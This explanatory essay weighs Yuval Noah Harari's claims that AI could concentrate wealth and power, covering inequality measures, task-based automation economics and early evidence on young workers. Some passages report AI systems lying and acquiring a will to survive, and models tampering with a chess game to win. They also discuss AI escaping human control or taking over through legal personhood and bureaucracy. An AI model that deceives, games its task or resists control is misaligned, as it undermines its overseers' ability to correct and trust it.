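# Harari's argument that AI could concentrate economic and political power, weighed against AI's promise of global progress

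## Who is Harari, and what background does the argument need?

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian and one of the best-selling writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2016 he has argued that AI may make many people economically unnecessary, concentrate wealth and power in a small elite or a few countries, and strengthen dictators. More recently he has added that power may pass from humans to AI systems themselves. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) takes its headline from a remark he made about this later concern: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human".

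Optimists, by contrast, hope that machines able to do skilled mental work will make medicine, education and most other goods cheap and plentiful for rich and poor alike. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* estimates that average income per person has risen about sixteenfold since 1800, and optimists expect AI to speed up that rise. This hope is often called "abundance", as in the title of The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Harari and the technologist Mustafa Suleyman. Harari acknowledges the benefits. In a March 2025 interview, The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans*, he praised AI that diagnoses disease where doctors are scarce, and self-driving cars that could prevent many of the million or more road deaths each year. The disagreement is mostly about who will receive the gains and hold power.

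Harari took a doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, first specialised in world, medieval and military history. One early book, *Special Operations in the Age of Chivalry*, covers medieval assassinations, abductions and sabotage. He became famous around 2014 with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species that grew out of his survey lectures in Jerusalem. His later books cover the future (*Homo Deus*), the present (*21 Lessons for the 21st Century*), and the history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI (*Nexus*). The World Economic Forum's profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*, lists total sales of more than 50 million copies in 65 languages and a fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to human survival.

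The World Economic Forum has given Harari his most prominent stage, its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. The Forum's *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) is a recording of one talk there, and he spoke again in 2020 and 2026. He is not trained in economics or computer science, which shows in his reliance on historical comparisons, above all with the industrial revolution and the mass armies of the twentieth century. Such comparisons can suggest what might happen, but testing them requires some economics and political science, including a few terms from each.

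### Measuring inequality

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's wages, rent or dividends. Wealth is what a person owns at one moment, minus debts. Wealth is distributed far more unequally than income. The World Inequality Lab, a research group that maintains a large database on inequality, estimates that the poorest half of the world's adults receive 8% of all income and own 2% of all wealth. Most of them live almost entirely on what they earn from work. If AI took over much of the work people do, what a person owned would matter much more than it does now.

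Economists track the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of assets such as land, buildings, machines and companies. (Statisticians often use GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, instead of national income. The two differ slightly.) The indicator in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) adds employees' pay, including employers' social contributions, to the part of self-employed people's earnings that counts as a reward for work. That part is an estimate, since a shopkeeper's earnings are partly a wage and partly a return on the shop. The labour share was 52.6% worldwide in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*. A fall in it usually widens inequality, because income from assets flows mainly to people who are already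 better off. But the labour share does not measure inequality directly, since a surgeon's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income.

A top share is the fraction of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1% or another small group. Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* reports that the richest 1% receive about 7% of pre-tax income in the Netherlands and about 21% in the United States. Top shares come closest to what Harari means by a small elite, though they don't show how income or wealth is distributed among the other 99%.

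The Gini coefficient takes in everybody. To calculate it, as Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* illustrates, line up the population from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that the poorest 10% receive together, then the poorest 20%, and so on. The result is the Lorenz curve. With perfect equality it is a straight diagonal; the more unequal the country, the further it sags below. Call the area between the diagonal and the curve A, and the area under the curve B. Then

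Gini = A / (A + B)

which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Take an imaginary country where the poorer half of the people split 20% of the income evenly and the richer half split 80% evenly. On a square with sides of length 1, A is 0.15 and B is 0.35, so the Gini is 0.30. The weakness of the measure is that very different societies can have the same score. A squeezed middle and a neglected bottom may look identical.

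All of these measures can describe a single country or the whole world, and the two results can move in opposite directions. In Germany, the income needed to enter the richest tenth is 4.5 times the income at the top of the poorest tenth; in the United States the ratio is 7. The gaps between regions are larger. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 report puts average income in North America and Oceania at about thirteen times the level in Sub-Saharan Africa, adjusted for price differences. Harari fears that AI will widen both kinds of gap. But a technology could, in principle, bring poor countries closer to rich ones while increasing inequality within each country, and growth in Asia over recent decades had something like the first of these effects.

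Our World in Data describes global income inequality as falling in recent decades, while the World Inequality Lab describes it as rising. They disagree partly because they use different data. The World Bank figures behind much of Our World in Data's account come from household surveys, which tend to miss the very rich. The Lab adds tax records and national accounts, and counts companies' retained profits as income for their owners. But for many countries it has to fill large gaps with estimates from similar places.

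The rest of the disagreement is about which people to look at. On the Lab's own numbers, the income of the poorest half of adults has grown by 1.8% a year since 1980, faster than that of the richest tenth (1.2%) but slower than that of every group from the richest thousandth upwards. The incomes of the extremely rich matter most for a claim about a tiny elite, but they are also the hardest to measure.

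Discussions of inequality can also confuse ratios with amounts. According to Our World in Data, the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth more than doubled between 1990 and 2026, while the threshold for the richest tenth rose by about half. But the poorest tenth's threshold rose by about $1.80 a day, and the richest tenth's by about $18. The relative gap shrank while the absolute gap grew, so a prediction that AI will "increase inequality" could be right about one and wrong about the other.

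### Economic power and political power

Economic power is control over income, wealth and the assets that production depends on. Political power is the ability to decide or influence what a state does and whom it obeys. They often go together, but a person can have one without the other. A billionaire, for example, may have no say over the police. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, used the Soviet Union to warn his wealthy audience about this. He pointed out that Stalin's state watched members of the Communist elite more closely than it watched anyone else, and the privileges Stalin granted them did not protect them from him.

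Money can nevertheless become political influence. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest 10% of citizens in France and South Korea provide the majority of political donations. This is evidence of who funds politics, but it is harder to establish what donors get in return, and donation figures alone are not enough. Countries have sometimes turned economic advantage into power over other countries by force. Harari's standard example is the nineteenth century, when Britain, and later Japan, industrialised early and used the advantage to conquer others.

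Political power also shapes economic power, since governments decide who pays taxes, who receives benefits and whose property the courts will protect. The Lab estimates that taxes and transfers reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania. Inequality rose sharply in the United Kingdom in the late 1980s but more gradually in the United States. Both countries faced similar pressures from world markets, and the economist Tony Atkinson took the contrast as a sign that national institutions and policies played a large part. If that is right, no technology determines the distribution of income by itself. Harari agrees, and told the Davos audience in 2020 that "Technology is never deterministic".

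Together, the two directions could form a loop in which large fortunes buy influence and that influence protects the fortunes. The Lab finds that effective income tax rates rise steadily for most of the population, then fall sharply for billionaires and people worth more than a hundred million. This pattern is consistent with such a loop, but it could also arise if very rich people were simply good at finding gaps in tax law that nobody had designed for them.

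Ordinary people can turn economic power into political power because rulers need them. Leverage, in this sense, is the influence people have because others depend on their work, taxes, military service or obedience. They can use it by striking or refusing to pay taxes. Harari's argument relies heavily on this idea. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk in New York, he foresaw a class with no military or economic usefulness "and, therefore, also no political power". He infers the loss of political power from the loss of usefulness, but citizens of a democracy also have votes, courts and the right to organise, which on paper don't depend on being useful. How far those rights would hold up without leverage is a separate question from whether AI will take people's jobs.

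### What AI can do in December 2026

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets by training it on text, code, images and other data. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. If a developer keeps the parameters private, it can set and change the terms on which others use the model, or cut off their access.

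An AI agent is a system that takes actions and makes choices over many steps, while a simple chatbot only answers. Given a fault in a program, an agent can search the code, try a repair, run the tests and try again if they fail. Harari uses the word more broadly. At Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI an agent rather than a tool because "It can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself". He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. Ten months earlier he had told The Week almost the reverse, that AI was like a knife because people decide how to use it (though in the same interview he also warned that humans might lose control of it within five to ten years). A system can carry out a long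 task without choosing its own aims, so the technical sense of "agent" doesn't commit anyone to either view.

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which generations of specialists had failed to solve. More than a billion people use AI.

Many of Harari's best-known statements about AI date from when it was much less capable. His examples in 2017 were self-driving cars, which people then expected in five to fifteen years, programs that diagnosed illness, and Amazon's book recommendations, which he called a "baby step". In 2020 he said at Davos that even fairly primitive AI, well short of robots in revolt, would be enough to upset the balance between countries. Those arguments therefore don't depend on the abilities AI has gained since.

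In both 2017 and 2020, Harari imagined a 50-year-old worker who loses a job to a machine and cannot retrain as a software engineer. The example treated software as safe work, though Harari already doubted in 2017 that humans would stay better than computers at programming. In a March 2025 interview, he said it would take 10 or 20 years for AI to write all the code. Less than two years later, agents can do a day's programming on their own. This makes his premise about what machines can do much easier to accept than when he first put it forward. It also makes the hope of abundance easier to accept, since the optimists were counting on machines that could do a day's skilled work cheaply. The billion users support the optimists' case on access too, but using a model gives a person no share in its profits and no vote on how its owner runs it.

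## What exactly does Harari claim, and how has the claim changed?

Harari has spread his argument across several books and many talks, with a different emphasis each time, and has never set it out as a list of premises. The fullest short version is *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an Atlantic essay he adapted from *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. With some additions from his other texts, its argument breaks down into six steps.

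### The argument in six steps

1. Machines come to match people in mental skills as well as manual ones. Earlier machines competed mainly in manual work. AI competes in thinking too, and Harari observes that "we don't know of any third kind of skill" in which people will always have an edge. This is a prediction.

2. Many people lose their economic value. New jobs will appear, but most will probably demand a lot of expertise, and they will change and vanish in their turn. Harari thinks some people will lack the stamina to keep retraining. By 2050, he writes, a "useless class" might emerge, meaning people whom the economic and political system no longer needs, whatever their worth to family and friends. This too is a prediction, though a hedged one.

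3. The owners of the technology collect the gains. In an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, wrote that wealth and power might go to "the tiny elite that owns the all-powerful algorithms". In 2018 he named data as the crucial asset, the successor to land and machinery. The claim is conditional, since he thinks regulating the ownership of data could prevent it.

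4. People whom the economy does not need lose political influence. This is a historical generalisation, which Harari projects forward. In the twentieth century, he argues, the masses tried to turn their vital role in the economy into political power. If the role goes, the power may go too.

5. AI makes central control efficient. A government can watch more people with fewer soldiers, and it can process information centrally that would have swamped Soviet planners. This is conditional on a government being willing to ignore privacy and pool everyone's data.

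6. The countries that lead in AI dominate the rest. Harari told Davos in 2020 that this would repeat the nineteenth century "if we aren't careful", which makes it a historical generalisation with a condition attached.

Harari's argument for step 1 is philosophical. He holds that animals, including humans, are assemblages of algorithms shaped by natural selection, and that a calculation gives the same result on a wooden abacus as on an iron one. He concludes that there is no reason to think machines can never do what people do. Even if one accepts the premises, this only rules out a permanent barrier. It doesn't establish when a machine will do a given job or at what price, which is what matters to the person doing that job now.

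Harari also argues, more practically, that a machine can replace a worker without matching everything a person can do. A Stone Age forager, who made spear points, tracked mammoths and treated wounds, would be immensely hard to replace, but a taxi driver or a heart specialist works in a much narrower niche. Computers can also share updates instantly, such as news of a new medicine, so he thinks it might make sense in some fields to replace all the humans even if some still do better work.

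Harari uses chess to argue that teamwork between people and machines may be only a phase. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Then in 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours and played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest. But chess is easier for AI than policing or medicine, where Harari suggests the same might happen, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can generate all the practice it needs by playing itself.

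The switch from algorithms to data in step 3 matters more than it might seem, because the comparison between data and land is rather loose. The owner of a field can keep other people off it, but data can be copied any number of times, as Harari points out, so controlling them depends on secrecy and law.

By 2026 Harari was putting more weight on infrastructure. In the public conversation *The next 50 years*, Harari (2026) observed that Rome could not move Egypt's wheat fields to Italy, and Britain could not move Malaya's rubber plantations to Cornwall, so some power stayed in the provinces. An AI empire could keep all the code and data at home. It could also fit its exports with a kill switch. Rome could not disable the swords its merchants had sold to the Goths, but a supplier of AI weapons might be able to turn them off remotely. Harari's example is the satellite internet service Starlink,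 which restricted access at times during the war in Ukraine. This is a good argument for step 6, though it applies only to systems that depend on the supplier's network, and not to an open-weight model running on a country's own computers.

Harari has become more cautious about step 5. In 2018 he wrote that the desire to concentrate information, once the main handicap of autocracies, "may become their decisive advantage". In a 2024 interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he called this "one prominent hypothesis" but argued that a centralised AI will sooner or later make terrible mistakes, and that a dictatorship has no mechanism to correct them.

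### If one step fails

The first four steps form an argument about work, the fifth is about surveillance, and the sixth is about relations between countries, so together they don't form a single argument.

If step 2 fails and nearly everyone still has a useful job in 2050, there is no useless class and step 4 applies to nobody. Steps 5 and 6 still stand, because governments can watch people who have jobs. Harari gives the example of a Palestinian labourer who, in October 2017, posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer at his workplace with the greeting "Good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him once they discovered the error.

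Step 3 could fail if governments taxed the gains and shared them out, and Harari allows for this. In 2017 he thought technology would probably make it feasible to feed and support people who did no work. On his account they would be comfortable but powerless, because nobody would need anything from them, so his argument does not require mass poverty.

The argument depends most on step 4. If people keep their political influence when the economy no longer needs them, they can tax the owners of AI and vote out governments that spy on them, which makes steps 3 and 5 reversible in a democracy. Harari's evidence for step 4 could also count against it. He says that Donald Trump and Brexit won in 2016 with the support of many people who feared they were losing their economic worth, and he reads this as a last attempt to use political power before it disappears. But the victories also suggest that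 votes can still be effective for a while after economic leverage has weakened. Step 6 would hold even if step 4 were wrong, because a citizen of Bangladesh has no vote in Washington or Beijing.

### Who ends up with the power?

All six steps leave humans in power, but Harari has gone back and forth on whether they would remain so. In *Homo Deus*, straight after the sentence about a tiny elite, he added that "the algorithms might themselves become the owners". He argued that the law already lets Toyota and Argentina own land and sue people, and that much of ancient Sumer belonged to imaginary gods, so an algorithm might own a transport empire without obeying any human. He also mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent AI might exterminate humanity, but presented it as other people's worry.

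In the 2018 essay, Harari argued nearly the opposite. He wrote that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He worried about who those masters would be, and imagined swarms of bots manipulating people's emotions to sell them a car, a politician or an ideology on behalf of a human elite.

His emphasis changed again in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed a mass audience that machines could write. In his Economist essay, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, Harari said that AI had gained a hold on civilisation by learning to produce language. In the talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), he raised the possibility that AI would become the first inorganic life form. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported his warning that AI could wipe humanity out.

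In the prologue to *Nexus* (2024), Harari writes that AI might "escape our control and enslave or annihilate us". In his interview with Gardels that year, he insisted that AI is an agent, not a tool. A printing press cannot choose which books to print, he said, but an AI can. He also warned dictators that if they bring AI into the palace, they are bringing in a subordinate they have no chance of controlling. Ambitious subordinates overthrew or assassinated dozens of Roman emperors, he said, while no emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution.

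Harari's knife remark of March 2025 is hard to explain as an earlier stage in his thinking, because he had already called AI an agent the year before. The Week had asked him whether AI would worsen inequality in Mumbai, and his point was that the outcome is open. At Davos in January 2026, he wanted to alarm leaders who thought AI would do as they wished, so he described it as a knife that makes its own decisions. Most likely he adapts the knife illustration to the point he is making.

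The Davos talk contained both versions of the danger. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, Harari first described AIs as immigrants who would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States, so somebody powerful would still give the orders. Later he told a story, which he admitted was "part myth, part history", about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries obeyed him only as long as it suited them, and then took over his country.

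He continued to make both versions of the claim through the rest of the year. In August, the Slovenian magazine Mladina introduced its interview with him, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), by saying he would explain why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. A few weeks later, El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that he had told The Economist's editor that AIs would take control of the financial system.

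### Legal persons and native bureaucrats

If AI is to take power from everyone, software without a body needs some way of doing it. Harari proposes two, which overlap.

One route to power that Harari describes is legal personhood. A legal person is an entity that can legally own property, sue and exercise certain other rights. Most are companies, but New Zealand has given the status to rivers and India to some gods. Harari argued at Davos that this personhood has so far been a fiction, because human executives, shareholders or trustees make the actual decisions, but that an AI could make them itself. If a state recognised AIs as legal persons, they could run companies, hire staff, go to court and donate to politicians with no human involved.

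If the United States took this step, other countries might find it hard to stay out, because they would have to let American AI companies in or cut themselves off from part of American finance. The step could also happen without any formal decision. Harari pointed out that bots have acted as persons on social media for at least a decade, though no country ever chose to grant them that role.

Less than five months later, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal category for AI-run companies with limited liability in an article for the Financial Times. Harari replied in the same newspaper. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* gives his headline as "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents". In the column, translated in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari's central objection is that a human chief executive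 has to weigh the company's success against the fear of prison, while an AI has no such fear and would be very good at finding loopholes. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as an early triumph of limited liability. Harari pointed out that it burned down Jayakarta, built Batavia on the ruins and governed for the benefit of its shareholders. He warned that AI companies could produce whole "AI states" that would be even harder to rebel against.

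According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, Milei replied that nobody can jail an ordinary company either, so courts fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. An AI that valued its own survival or resources would have reason to avoid all three. He also argued that autonomous businesses may appear whatever the law says, and that recognising them would give the authorities something to regulate.

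The second argument is stronger than the first. An AI with no interest in surviving would have no reason to fear dissolution, and one that did want to survive is close to what Harari fears. But Harari's chosen precedent, the Dutch East India Company, is also a problem for him, because humans ran it. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) recalls that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for resisting its demand for exclusive trade. Its directors had bodies and could in principle have gone to prison, but that did not restrain them.

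If a company managed by AI has human shareholders, the AI makes money for them while limited liability protects them from its mistakes, which makes a human elite richer. Power passes to AI only if the company has no human owners, which is the case Harari described at Davos. As of June 2026, neither kind of company was close to being legalized in Argentina, according to the website Mentat, which found no such company in the bill the government had actually filed. Idaho and Utah had by then passed laws stating that AI is not a legal person.

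The other way is through paperwork. In a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, released on 30 October 2026, Harari answered the objection that an AI dropped in a jungle could never mine iron or build an army of robots. The technology adviser Neely (2026) summarises his argument in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*. Every intelligence depends on a habitat, and people have spent thousands of years building one in which documents can achieve what force does. A banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving the right papers through the financial system. Harari calls AI a native bureaucrat because it can hold more of those papers than any banker, lawyer or bishop.

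Harari made much the same case in his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford. According to the description in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, he expects AI to take over decisions about bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes.

This explains how AI could hold power without robots, but not why the power would belong to the AI. A bank that lets software approve loans can take that task back. Harari's favourite existing example is social media, where algorithms now do the job of newspaper editors, a job that helped launch the careers of both Lenin and Mussolini in the twentieth century. Yet he told The Week that these algorithms promote fear and anger because their goal is to keep people on the platform. The companies chose that goal and profit from it. Neely concludes more modestly that once an organisation connects a system's output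 to money and permissions, somebody should know which decisions the system can trigger without a human signature and who can contest them. This holds whether or not AI counts as an agent.

### Two theories or two stages?

Harari has changed his mind about whether AI would have to be conscious to disobey people. In 2018 he linked rebellion to consciousness. Science fiction imagined computers waking up and turning on people, and he saw no particular reason to expect them to become conscious. In 2026 he still says there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, but he no longer thinks they need feelings to disobey. He told the Davos audience that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and have already learned to lie. The 2018 essay looks like the exception, because *Homo Deus*, which described unconscious AIs owning transport empires, had not made disobedience depend on consciousness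 either.

The two versions could still describe successive stages, in which an elite gains power by using AI, hands it more and more decisions, and eventually loses control. Vortigern loses control this way, and so does the emperor with an ambitious general. The sequence also fits what Harari said in London in October 2026, in the conversation published by The Nerve. He said that "Right now, we are still in control", but that the wrong decisions could soon put the world in the hands of "something else". Even the 2018 essay has a section on people gradually handing authority to algorithms because the algorithms choose better than they do.

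In *The next 50 years*, Harari warns that an imperial power could use a kill switch to turn off another country's AI whenever it liked. This is hard to reconcile with his ridicule, in the same conversation, of Silicon Valley for thinking it can create a god and keep it as a slave. A working switch would mean humans are still in charge, but if he is right that such an AI can't be controlled, the switch may stop working and the empire has less to gain than he says. He could reasonably reply that the switch will work on today's systems and fail on later ones, but he doesn't explain how or when that would change.

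The two versions also need different evidence. Figures on who owns AI companies help assess the first but are of very little use for the second, which depends on whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them. Harari's column on Argentina, in Ratopati's translation, cites an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in which AI models facing defeat by a powerful chess program repeatedly tampered with the game to win. The models broke the rules, but the researchers had given them the task of winning. An AI that will cheat to carry out its instructions is dangerous, but it is neither the perfectly obedient servant of 2018 nor a mercenary with plans of its own.

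### Is this a sound way to argue?

In a 2022 essay for *Current Affairs*, one of the best-known attacks on Harari's method, the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan argued that he sacrifices accuracy for storytelling and listed scientific errors in his books. She also quoted his suggestion in *Homo Deus*, published a few years before COVID-19, that the era when people stood helpless before natural epidemics was probably over. Neely, who is fairly sympathetic, found that the forecasts in the Milan talk had "more elegance than evidence".

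The complaint is fair about his use of analogy. In London he argued that no less intelligent creature has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. That is true, but humans build AI systems, choose what to train them on and pay for their electricity, while chickens had no such influence over humans. The comparison gives a reason to worry, but it is no basis for estimating how likely loss of control is, because these differences might help humans keep control.

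Harari's standard defence is that he deals in possibilities, but he also makes forecasts. He told Davos in 2020, "Of course, this is not a prophecy", and much of his writing uses "might" and "if". That defence is good when he describes a scenario so that people can avoid it, since a warning that works will look wrong afterwards. But in the 2020 speech he also stated that "Automation will soon eliminate millions upon millions of jobs", a forecast already old enough to check, and that within a couple of decades the number of people able to understand the financial system would be "exactly zero". In 2026 he told Davos that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI".

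## Will AI make most people economically unnecessary?

For two centuries people have feared that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment, and so far they have been wrong. Harari accepts this in the *Homo Deus* excerpt, explaining that new professions replaced the old ones and that there was always something people did better than machines. But he adds that "this is not a law of nature". People who lost manual work to machines could move into mental work. If machines take over mental work too, he sees no third kind of skill for people to fall back on.

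He also distrusts experts who declare a job safe. In 2004 the professors Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of work that nobody could automate in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were trying to automate it. Machines also have the advantage of being able to work as a network. Two self-driving cars meeting at a junction could act as parts of one system, which would make them less likely than human drivers to misread each other. Harari doubts that teams of people and machines will last, because they did not last in chess.

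His last reason is that workers may have to retrain repeatedly. In the Atlantic essay, Harari expects "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions", with no point at which the job market settles down. A 40-year-old insurance agent might have to become a designer of virtual worlds, then find within ten years that algorithms design those better too. He writes in *Homo Deus* that the "crucial problem is creating new jobs that humans perform better than algorithms."

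Dividing skills into manual and mental leaves out work that customers value because a person does it. Computers have long played chess better than any human, for example, yet spectators still follow human champions. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on an online forum, lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship as other work of this kind. But very few people make a living from chess, so this exception would matter for most workers only if it were much larger in care, teaching or hospitality.

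### How automation removes and creates work

Economists usually study automation by looking at tasks, because most jobs are bundles of tasks and a machine may take over only some of them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the task model, in which firms decide how much labour and capital to use and which tasks to give to each. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that most research on AI and jobs now uses.

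Take an imaginary insurer that settles 1,000 claims a week. Each claim takes two hours of paperwork and two hours of talking to the customer, and each employee works 40 hours. The number of people the company needs is

employees = claims per week × human hours per claim / 40

which comes to 100. Now suppose AI takes over the paperwork. Human time falls to two hours per claim, and the company needs only 50 people. This loss is the displacement effect.

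But claims now cost less to settle, so the insurer cuts its prices and attracts more customers. If claims rise to 1,600 a week, it needs 80 people. Economists call this gain the productivity effect. People also have to check the AI's decisions and handle customers' appeals. If that adds half an hour of human work per claim, the insurer needs another 20 people, which brings it back to 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the effect of such new tasks reinstatement, because it brings labour back into production.

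The result depends on how much money the software saves. If it costs almost as much as the clerks it replaces, prices barely fall. With 1,200 claims a week, the insurer needs 60 people to talk to customers and 15 to check decisions, so a quarter of the jobs have gone. Economists call this "so-so automation", and it can be worse for workers than a machine that makes the product much cheaper. The example also leaves out the rest of the economy. People who save money on insurance will spend it on something else, which creates jobs there, but some of the new customers may have come from a rival insurer that now needs fewer staff.

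In Harari's scenario, AI also talks to the customers and checks its own decisions. Human hours per claim then fall to zero, so the company needs no workers, however many claims it receives. This is possible in the task model, but only if AI takes over new tasks about as fast as they appear.

New tasks have not always kept up with automation, even without modern AI. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry-level data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. This gives Harari some support, although they were explaining slower growth in employment, not a fall.

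### If AI were better at everything

Even if AI became better than people at every task, many economists would still expect people to have work because of comparative advantage. This principle explains why a country can gain from trade even when its partner makes everything more efficiently. Each producer does best by specialising in whatever it gives up the least to make.

Imagine that in one hour a computer can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. The computer is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for every lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. If there is more demand than the computers can meet, it makes sense to leave the teaching to people.

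The teacher's maximum wage follows from the same figures. Someone who teaches one lesson frees a tenth of an hour of computer time, so an employer would pay up to the price of that time. If computer time costs $1,000 an hour, the teacher can earn as much as $100 an hour. By this reasoning, very capable machines could make people richer as long as computer time stayed scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, points out that American wages rose enormously while machines pushed people out of farming and then factory work.

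If computers become plentiful and computer time falls to $10 an hour, the most anyone will pay the teacher is $1. The teacher still has the same comparative advantage in teaching, but can't live on the wage. Cheaper computing would also make contracts and lessons cheaper, so the teacher's pay might buy as much legal advice as before. But it would probably buy less food and housing, because those need land and energy, which are harder to increase and which data centres also use.

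Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, raises this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Barnett accepts that average wages rose through two centuries of automation. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have some uses, mostly in entertainment, but are far fewer than before the car. A reader commenting on another essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, writes that comparative advantage applies in Africa too, yet about a billion people there cannot afford a healthy diet.

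Comparative advantage is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks people will have literally nothing to do, but Harari doesn't need to claim that. Almost everybody can do something that somebody would pay a few cents for. His useless class could consist of people whose work is worth less than it costs to live. How soon that might happen depends on how quickly the supply of computing grows compared with the demand for it, as well as on what AI can do. (People could still live on income from other sources, which is a question about how the economy divides income between labour and capital.)

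### The 47% estimate

Harari's most specific evidence in *Homo Deus* came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers. Harari presented their odds for individual occupations as forecasts for 2033. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters had a 99% chance of losing their jobs to algorithms, cashiers 97%, waiters and paralegals 94%, bus drivers 89%, construction labourers 88%, and archaeologists only 0.7%.

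*The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that Frey and Osborne had estimated how susceptible jobs were to computerisation. A susceptible job can survive for decades because a person is cheaper, customers like dealing with one, or the law requires one. Harari recognises this for archaeologists, whom he considers safe partly because nobody would make much money by automating them. For the other occupations, he assumes that employers will automate whatever computers might be able to do.

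Estimates of automation risk also tend to be higher for whole occupations than for tasks, as Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn showed in 2016. One paralegal may spend all day searching documents while another spends most of it with clients, so software that replaces the first may only help the second.

Thirteen of the twenty years have passed, and total employment in the United States has not fallen on anything like this scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job displacement associated with AI up to June 2026. Most of the occupations that Harari lists are manual or service jobs, and employment outside white-collar work has been growing. It rose by 4.4 million between April 2023 and the autumn of 2026, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a report for the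 news site Axios. An increase that large could conceal the near-disappearance of a small occupation such as telemarketing, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the loss of most jobs for waiters, cashiers and construction labourers.

Some of the list may still turn out to be right in the seven years that remain. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect American employment over the next decade to shrink in retail and transport, where cashiers and bus drivers work, but to grow in construction. They think the economy could create more jobs overall than automation replaces.

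### Fewer openings for young workers

The clearest sign of a change so far is in the hiring of people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied this in *No Widespread Displacement* and the longer paper behind it, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025, revised August 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, or how far AI can help with their tasks, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

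In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. The 19% measures the gap between the two groups of occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others at the end, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

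The details are fairly consistent with AI being the cause. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they use it mainly as an aid.

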